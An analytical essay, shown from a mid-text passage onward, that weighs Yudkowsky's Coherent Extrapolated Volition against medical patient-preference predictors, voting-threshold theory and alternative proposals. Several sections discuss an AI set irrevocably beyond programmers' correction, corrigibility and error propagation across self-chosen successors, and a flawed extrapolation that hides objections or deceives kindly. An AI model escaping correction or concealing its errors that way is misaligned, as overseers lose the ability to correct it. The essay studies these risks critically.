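The researchers then tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule, based on national surveys, predicted that everyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would want it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

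The rule and the surrogates were about equally accurate, but they may be wrong about different people. In one survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be wrong about everyone else in that situation. Surrogates make many mistakes too, but they have some chance of knowing that a particular patient is unusual.

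A hospital that learned to identify such patients could treat them differently. A machine that sets one background rule for humanity can't do this, even if it predicts every dissenter's view perfectly, because dissenters live under the same rule as everyone else.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed predictor, which would use a large survey to link treatment preferences to facts such as age, sex and insurance status. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies, including one by Smucker and colleagues (2000), as evidence that this predictor might well be more accurate than most next of kin. But Earp and colleagues think it would fail patients whose preferences differ greatly from those of similar people.

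They therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on material about one patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about values. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Her own writing might suggest that she would accept it, even if survey data suggested that most women like her would refuse.

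The evidence that personal data helps is still thin. In a later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues that was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as a typical surrogate. They also cite the 85% that Joon Sung Park's team reported for AI agents based on interviews, and say that such accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But Park's figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it isn't comparable with the surrogates' 68%.

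Some critics think that even an accurate predictor could fail to respect the patient. On a strict version of this view, a decision should depend only on reasons and evidence the patient would have considered, which would usually exclude statistics about similar people. Earp and colleagues reply that their predictor uses the patient's own material. They also argue that critics hold a machine to a higher standard than a relative. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, few people would insist that she understand why.

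This reply is persuasive when the patient has expressed a view, but weaker when the predictor has to infer one from other evidence, as a machine extrapolating humanity's volition would usually have to do.

Patients may also care about how other people work out their wishes. Earp and colleagues would let them decline the predictor in advance, or choose what data it may use. They cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Surrogates may see this differently. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

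The 2004 essay allows for people who don't want a machine to predict them. If the machine finds that humanity would object to being predicted, the attempt is supposed to fail harmlessly. But the machine would have to predict people to find out that they objected, whereas a hospital can ask its patients whether they object before they lose the ability to answer.

Better predictions also won't help if nobody acts on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. Surrogates may not be trying to follow those preferences. In another study, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on what the patient would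 have preferred.

### Predicted consent and actual consent

A prediction that someone would agree is evidence about a choice they haven't made. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a conscious patient would accept an operation still has to ask, and the patient is entitled to refuse, even for a bad reason. Yudkowsky accepted a similar principle between humans, saying that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

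Consent from 80% of humanity would also not be consent from the other 20%. Elections bind people who voted for the losing side, but those people had a chance to campaign and can try again next time. People who lose a predicted vote get neither chance, and might not know that they lost.

Hibbard wanted the AI to keep interacting with humanity instead of computing a collective volition in advance. This contrast is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky's essay, which expects the first procedure to replace itself, but asking people as the process continued would give them a chance to correct it. Yudkowsky thought a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for answers.

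His worry about dependence is reasonable, but a machine that never explains itself can't turn predicted agreement into actual agreement. For wishes at short distance, a machine could easily do this by explaining the wish and asking people whether they agree. At long distance, no explanation would make sense to people, so actual consent is impossible, and the prediction is probably also least reliable.

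The best argument for acting on predicted consent is that sometimes there is nothing better. Earp and colleagues point out that no method can confirm what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and that some patients have no surrogate. Doctors treat an unconscious accident victim without permission because they can't ask and waiting could be fatal. Yudkowsky's "emergency first aid" for civilisation relies on a similar argument. If a disaster were about to kill everyone, a reliable forecast that 80% of people would want the machine to stop it seems enough to justify intervening, provided the machine did little else.

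That argument doesn't extend to everything a reflective humanity might want. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent only when the treatment can't wait, and only until the patient can decide. Most adults can already answer questions about their future, even if they can't answer as the wiser people the machine is trying to predict. An unconscious patient also once had views about how to live, whereas the extrapolated people have never existed.

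In medicine, too, what people would choose can differ from what they would want on reflection. The bioethicist Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would make or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues chose the patient's values. They would not reject intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped the patient from consenting. Yudkowsky treated Fred's hatred of Steve in much the same way. This may serve people well if they would regret giving in to the fear or hatred. But the predictor would then recommend treatment despite predicting that the patient would refuse it, so its recommendation could not count as predicted consent.

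Yudkowsky expected people to vote directly once they knew enough that their decisions matched their volitions more closely. In a hospital, a patient who recovers can speak for themselves, and other people can judge whether the patient is ready to decide. Under CEV, the same extrapolation that can override people's present decisions would also determine when their decisions were good enough to count.

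## Is an approximate extrapolation enough to choose the next value-setting process?

An extrapolation that decides when people are ready to vote has great power over them, but under CEV the first extrapolation should not keep that power for long. Its main task is to find out which procedure humanity would prefer in its place. An approximation might be good enough for this even if nobody would trust it to settle humanity's values permanently. Similarly, an interim assembly has to produce a constitution that people want, but it doesn't have to govern a country well for a century, and later assemblies can amend the parts of the constitution it got wrong.

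Yudkowsky thought the programmers could spend years adjusting the initial dynamic, which could also make obvious improvements to itself before attempting a complete rewrite. He compared it to an AI that starts out just clever enough to improve its own code and reaches superintelligence by doing so repeatedly. The programmers could also have the initial dynamic work out what code humanity would want to run, which is a broader question than how people would like their volitions extrapolated. Humanity could then correct even the programmers' faith in extrapolation.

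Much then depends on the first replacement of the value-setting process. Arbital suggests that programmers would have to teach CEV to an AI that already understood what they meant by their instructions, and that this understanding would depend on a system for learning goals. This arrangement is guaranteed to last only until the AI first rewrites itself. After that, an error can be corrected only by procedures whose selection it may have affected.

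### Starting with everyone at once

Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue that the first procedure should extrapolate humanity as a whole instead of granting each person their own wish. A design that grants individual wishes still needs rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when people's wishes affect one another. No single person's volition could change those rules, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. A collective procedure could change its own rules. For example, it could start with the people alive today and let them decide whether chimpanzees should count as citizens.

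A collective procedure could hand over to an individual one if humanity turned out to prefer individual wishes. Yudkowsky thought an individual procedure could not hand over to a collective one, and said he would have started with individuals if the handover had worked in that direction instead.

The asymmetry is probably less complete than he suggests. If the rules let people make agreements, the owners of separate worlds could form a common government, though anyone could stay out. A collective procedure can also close off options, since a majority could exclude a minority from all later decisions. Starting with a collective procedure keeps more options open for humanity as a whole, but fewer for a person who expects to lose the vote.

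The procedure also has to allow its own replacement, which is why Yudkowsky had second thoughts about requiring more agreement for larger changes. If people have to compromise to change the rules, they also have to compromise to remove that requirement. But if a strong enough win can replace the whole procedure, a mistaken forecast could replace it too. Requiring 99% agreement would prevent most mistaken changes to a worse procedure, but also most changes to a better one.

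### How close is the threshold?

Suppose the initial dynamic adopts a proposal about its successor if at least 75% of people would accept it. A forecast that 78% to 82% would accept it is enough to conclude that the proposal passes. If the requirement is 80%, the same forecast gives the proposal only about an even chance of passing, however sure the forecaster is of the interval.

Greater precision therefore helps only when the predicted share is near the threshold. Huang and colleagues' best language model could support only a wide interval, from about 66% to 94%. Even that would be enough for a simple majority rule, though not quite for a two-thirds rule. But the interval was for present opinion, and there is no comparable figure for what people would think after reflection.

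*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives an example of how much can depend on the voting threshold. Tax and bond measures for Californian schools used to need two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, which needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 reduced the requirement to 55%. It passed with 53.4%, so it would have failed under either the old requirement or the new one. A forecaster with a two-point margin of error could have been confident that it would win a majority, but not that it would fall short of 55%.

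The initial dynamic needs a threshold for support before it can derive a better threshold from humanity's extrapolated volition, and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) doesn't specify one. If a proposal has about 80% support, whether the programmers set the threshold at 75% or 85% would affect the result more than any likely improvement in the forecast.

### Many claims at once

One accepted proposal isn't a design. The successor needs answers about who counts, how to weigh strong wishes, what a majority may do to a minority, and how people can change the procedure again. Suppose the design depends on 69 claims, each of which has a 99% chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 69 are right is

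$$0.99^{69}\approx0.50.$$

If the errors are related, the chance that no claim fails could be from 31% to 99%. The low end applies if no two claims ever fail together, because their 1% chances of failure then add up to 69%, and the high end applies if they always fail together. Shared error raises this chance, but it also means that a failure affects the whole design.

A forecaster could recover the lost confidence by using wider intervals. For a 99% chance that all 69 independent claims are right, each needs a confidence of about 99.985%. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval of plus or minus 2 points only has to grow to about plus or minus 3. Checking that the stated confidence is accurate is much harder, because it would take more than 20,000 forecasts without a miss, compared with about 300 for claims made with 99% confidence.

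However, many misses do no harm. If the threshold is 75% and the forecast is 78% to 82%, a true share of 76% or 84% is outside the interval but leads to the same decision. A miss matters only if the true share is on the other side of the threshold from the forecast and the design depends on the answer. If nine misses in ten are harmless, 69 independent claims have a 93% chance of including no harmful miss, compared with a 50% chance of including no miss at all.

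If the forecast is centred on 80% and the threshold is 75%, ordinary forecasting errors are unlikely to cause a wrong decision. Even if they were typically twice as large as the forecaster believed, fewer than one in a thousand would cross the threshold. But digital twins are typically off by about 14 points on a question where 80% agree, which is well over the 5-point margin. An approximation could therefore plausibly suffice for proposals with overwhelming support, provided that the forecaster has no large shared error.

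### Do errors shrink or grow?

A wrong decision in the first round would matter less if later rounds corrected it. Suppose that $e$ is the fraction of important questions that a procedure answers wrongly, and that its successor answers a fraction $e'$ wrongly, where

$$e'=ce+d.$$

The number $c$ measures how much of the old error carries over, and $d$ is the new error each round adds. The table starts with $e=0.10$ and sets $d=0.02$. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

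| $c$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

When $c$ is 0.5, the error falls toward $d/(1-c)$, which is 0.04, but never reaches zero. When $c$ is 0.8, each round removes a fifth of the old error and adds the same amount of new error, so the total stays the same. When $c$ is 1.2, the error roughly quadruples in five rounds.

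The value of $c$ can matter more than the accuracy of the first extrapolation. After five rounds, an initial error of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.05 if $c$ is 0.5, while an initial error of 0.05, half the one in the table, grows to 0.27 if $c$ is 1.2. Yudkowsky was right that a rough start could be enough, but only if the process corrects itself.

He expects this because the people in the extrapolation would object to mistakes. The machine looks ahead for things they would regret, and if they would predictably be horrified later, it changes the rules now. This would probably catch many blunders, such as a successor that protected people's lives but ignored their wish for liberty. But the people who object are only predictions, and Yudkowsky wrote in his June 2004 message that the collective volition would also make the decisions about the AI's own code. A flaw in the extrapolation could therefore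 cause a mistake and also conceal the objection to it. For example, if the predicted people care too little about privacy, they will choose a successor that neglects privacy and see nothing wrong with it.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried about errors that persist in this way. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his argument that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. An AI with a distorted version of a person's preferences will therefore probably pass the distortion on to the AIs it builds, and the distortion may grow if AIs fail to pass on their values accurately. Christiano preferred a corrigible AI, meaning one that helps people correct it. Such an AI would want its successors to share the person's real preferences, even where its own differ. He thought a wide range of imperfect corrigible AIs would improve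 themselves this way, and called that range a broad basin of attraction.

In the formula, $c$ is about 1 for an AI that faithfully copies its distorted preferences, and corrigibility should make $c$ smaller. CEV is corrigible in this sense only while the programmers can still halt it. Yudkowsky expected that the programmers would eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and have no further special role. After that, the reflective people whose preferences the AI should match would exist only in the AI's predictions.

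*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects to Christiano's image of a basin. It describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers test a design, work out what is wrong with it and fix it. Corrigibility keeps the AI from interfering with that work, but the engineers still have to do it. If this is right, the error shrinks only as fast as people can find and understand mistakes, and nobody can find all the mistakes in an extrapolation by comparing it with the perfect one.

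In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Ben Goertzel described giving a probabilistic reasoning system sets of inconsistent beliefs to repair step by step. At each step, the system replaced a belief with one that fitted the others better. It sometimes ended with beliefs very different from the original ones, even when there was a consistent set close to the originals. Goertzel gave no figures, and consistent beliefs aren't necessarily correct, so this is only weak evidence about $c$.

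Jang and colleagues' simulations of South Korea's nuclear poll provide slightly more evidence, although they tested one step of extrapolation rather than a change of procedure. The six models' estimates of support were off by an average of 17 points before the simulated citizens received any information and about 18 points after discussion. The error grew for four models and shrank for two. The models were not trained for the task, but their results give no reason to assume that simulated reflection removes errors in the starting point.

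Goertzel also suggested testing his own design on simple artificial agents whose goals and beliefs researchers write down. Researchers could use the same set-up to measure $c$ by putting a known error into the first procedure, letting the agents choose several successors in turn, and seeing whether the results came closer to those of a version without the error.

### Rules that choose rules

Even without errors, a procedure that chooses its own replacement may never settle. Barbera and Jackson studied this with a simple model. In it, $n$ people vote on whether to change the status quo, and a change needs at least $s$ votes. Each person favours the change with some probability, independently of everyone else, and gains 1 if their preferred side wins and 0 if it loses. Before they know which side they will be on, they can vote on $s$ itself, using the current rule. A rule is self-stable if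 no alternative would get enough votes to replace it.

Some societies have no self-stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three people each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, a fourth has a 3/8 chance and a fifth has a 3/16 chance. The first three most prefer a rule that requires two votes for change, while the other two prefer stricter rules. If the current rule requires three votes, the first three have enough votes to reduce it to two. But once two votes are enough, the other two can raise it back to three. The other possible rules aren't self-stable either.

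A separate rule for amendments can stop the cycle. If ordinary decisions need two votes and changes to the rule need three, the two people who want a stricter rule can't get it. Barbera and Jackson prove that a constitution with simple majority rule for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. But unanimity would let one person preserve the programmers' first solution forever, which is the kind of stability Yudkowsky came to worry about.

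A voting rule can be self-stable, meaning that a vote held under it wouldn't replace it, without being the best rule available. Suppose that in a society of 16, five people each have a 1% chance of favouring change and the other 11 each have a 99% chance. Rules that require 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes are self-stable. Simple majority rule, which requires nine, would give people the greatest total expected benefit, but the 11 who usually favour change have enough votes to replace it with a rule requiring six. If the same 16 people started with a rule requiring 13, they would keep it, so the stable rule a society ends up with can depend on the rule it starts with.

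The model also depends on people not yet knowing how they will vote. Once they know, the losing side under a simple majority rule or a stricter one never has enough votes to change the rule in its favour. Extrapolated people would know far more about what they want than real voters do, so they might judge each possible successor procedure by whether it gave them the result they already preferred. That would make it harder to replace the first procedure through a vote on neutral principles.

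The economist Semih Koray set a more demanding test in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000). He asked whether a society that used a voting rule to choose between that rule and its rivals would end up with the same rule. Suppose nine friends are picking a restaurant. Four want Thai. Three prefer Italian, then Indian, then Thai, and two prefer Indian, then Italian, then Thai. Under plurality rule, the option with the most first choices wins, so they eat Thai. In a run-off between the top two, Italian beats Thai by five votes to four. If the friends use plurality rule to choose between these two rules, the five who prefer Italian to Thai vote for the run-off, and plurality rule loses.

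Koray proved that among rules that treat all options alike and adopt any option everyone ranks first, only dictatorial rules always choose themselves. A dictator has no reason to switch because no other rule can give the dictator a better result.

Koray's result is less damaging to CEV than it sounds. He required a rule to choose itself whatever people's preferences were, whereas CEV only has to work for the preferences of actual humanity. His framework also uses only how people rank the options, while the 2004 essay takes into account how strongly they feel. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) also showed that some non-trivial rules pass Koray's test if a constitution first excludes inefficient rivals.

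The initial dynamic doesn't need to choose itself, because Yudkowsky designed it to be replaced by something better. A problem arises if every successor also rejects itself. Programmers could prevent this by excluding some rivals in advance, but they would then be making part of humanity's choice themselves.

### Different starts, different endings

Yudkowsky accepted that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard. The machine could look for one that stood out. If several remained, he didn't mind which one humanity got, as long as the result was a good place to live. He pointed out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the distant future.

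This is reasonable if all the possible endings are good. If some are bad, $c$ will not be the same everywhere. Starting points well inside the range that leads to a good ending would converge on it despite their differences. Near the edge of that range, a tiny difference could send one procedure to a good ending and another to a bad one. The first extrapolation would then need to be accurate enough to avoid the edge, even though its designers would not know where the edge was.

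If the extrapolation could end in several places, that would also weaken one of the main political arguments for CEV. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first procedure. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence, because the answer shouldn't depend on which of them builds the AI. But if different definitions of volition lead towards different groups' values, each group has a reason to insist on its own definition. Yudkowsky didn't know whether cautious AI projects would have anything to fight over, and hoped they could agree not to care while they didn't know, but better forecasts could make that agreement harder to keep.

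A single detail of the design can matter enormously. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a bargaining scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed. The participants negotiate, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 99% of people would, as dictators, create a world worth +1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failing to agree is

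$$0.99\times1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01.$$

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would do better to give the malicious 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to harm them.

Predicting people's wishes more accurately wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in how the scheme combines them. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include himself. The case for a merely satisfactory start depends on programmers being able to recognise one.

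### Stopping, judging and voting

If spread and muddle are too great for the AI to find agreement, Yudkowsky would let it try extrapolating further or change the order in which it considers things, instead of stopping. But he wanted it to test very few alternatives and accept the first satisfactory one. This limit matters because searching for agreement favours models that make people look too much alike. An AI that tried thousands of definitions could find one under which humanity seemed almost unanimous.

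Repeated attempts by the programmers have a similar effect. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts at defining CEV, the one that passed inspection would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose that inspectors approve every sound design and one in ten unsound ones. If a fifth of all designs are sound, the first one to pass has a 71% chance of being sound. If only one in fifty is sound, the chance is 17%. A long run of failures suggests that sound designs are rare, as in the second case.

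The Last Judge could catch errors that spread doesn't reveal, but the job would be hard. Yudkowsky thought a good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today, just as people in 1800 would have hated some things about America in 2000. Many abolitionists, for instance, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Suppose that nine in ten bad futures would horrify the judge, but so would half of the good ones. Horror would then multiply the odds that a future was bad by only 1.8. A lack of horror would be more informative, since it would cut those odds to a fifth of what they were.

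A judge's approval is worth having, and because Yudkowsky limits the judge to a single yes-or-no answer, the judge has little room to steer the result. But if the first output is a new value-setting process, the judge also has to predict what that process will do, including what it might choose as its replacement. Yudkowsky thought that the theory behind the AI would determine whether it needed a judge at all. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Before starting the AI irrevocably, the programmers would have to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI worked sensibly. They could partly test this by planting known flaws in a design and seeing whether the AI found them.

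The later switch to direct voting is potentially the strongest safeguard, because it would let real people correct predictions about themselves. In the 2004 essay, the switch happens gradually and without a separate rule, which Yudkowsky considered elegant. But without such a rule, an extrapolation that underestimates people's readiness could postpone the votes that would expose its mistake, and a successor that abandons CEV might never hold those votes.

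A scheduled vote, say every ten years, would avoid this delay. It is the kind of additional rule Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of the initial dynamic, since it adds complexity and might be hard to remove. It still seems worth including if people have the power to replace the procedure, because it is one of the few ways to reduce $c$ that don't rely on the extrapolation being right about itself.

### Combining the values people have now

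In 2010, Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition, which starts with each person's existing goals and beliefs instead of predicting their reflective values. The method searches for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, simple, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible to what people already think.

Goertzel disliked how much CEV would presume to know. In his version of the Fred example, Fred wants to marry Susie but believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust. An extrapolation shows that he is attracted to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that without this attraction he would reject the marriage. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that overruled them on such grounds. He also thought that discovering this for himself was part of being Fred.

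The design's main advantage is that present opinions can be measured. Pollsters can ask a random sample, then use the answers to correct a model's errors and check its confidence estimates. The values would also change as people changed, so real reflection could gradually correct them.

The programmers still have important choices to make, such as how to combine people's views. Suppose four people want a tax of 0% and one wants 10%. Minimising the average distance from their views gives a rate of 0%, minimising the average squared distance gives 2%, and minimising the largest distance gives 5%. Goertzel listed this kind of choice among his proposal's many free parameters. He considered the freedom a strength because different groups could produce different versions, and he suspected that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone described it precisely.

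An obvious objection to Goertzel's design is that the result would include people's present mistakes and prejudices. Goertzel accepted that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would, and suggested using the goals people express when they are reflective. That would exclude what people want in a rage, but not calm beliefs they would give up after years of thought. His design is a better candidate than CEV for a first procedure that people can check, but it is worse for finding out what they would think if they were wiser.

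### A floor that wishes cannot override

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated preferences as a target. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and argue that faithfully reproducing such values would help preserve them. They want AI to pursue competence, meaning that it solves people's problems, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They think the AI should adapt to the people it serves where reasonable values differ within these limits, such as on how to balance economic growth against conservation.

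Like CEV, they favor what people aspire to over what people currently choose, but they object that CEV makes everything depend on what humanity would want, which requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They base their own limits on the idea that almost any set of goals is easier to achieve with accurate information, competent help, honesty and predictable rules. They also point out that CEV presupposes accuracy and competence, since it is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

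If an extrapolation predicts that an idealised humanity would approve of some lies told out of kindness, an AI following CEV would tell them, while one following Kazeev and Phan's rules would not. A fixed rule of honesty is especially useful when the extrapolation may be wrong, because people can correct an AI much more easily if it reports its own errors. A faulty extrapolation might predict that they would rather not know about them.

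Fixed limits can also preserve the mistakes of whoever writes them, which is why Yudkowsky did not include a list of rights. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice of limits belongs to a particular tradition, and propose publishing the limits with reasons and letting affected communities challenge them. The limits also need interpretation. For example, European law can require search engines to omit certain results about a person, which conflicts with the paper's definition of honesty. Kazeev and Phan would have the AI comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it can.

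Lawfulness is the hardest limit to apply to a successor process, because the successor might be a new legislature or constitution. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as predictable and uniform application of rules rather than obedience to every statute. This definition would rule out bribery and arbitrary power under any constitution, but it wouldn't determine which constitution to choose or how many people have to agree to it.
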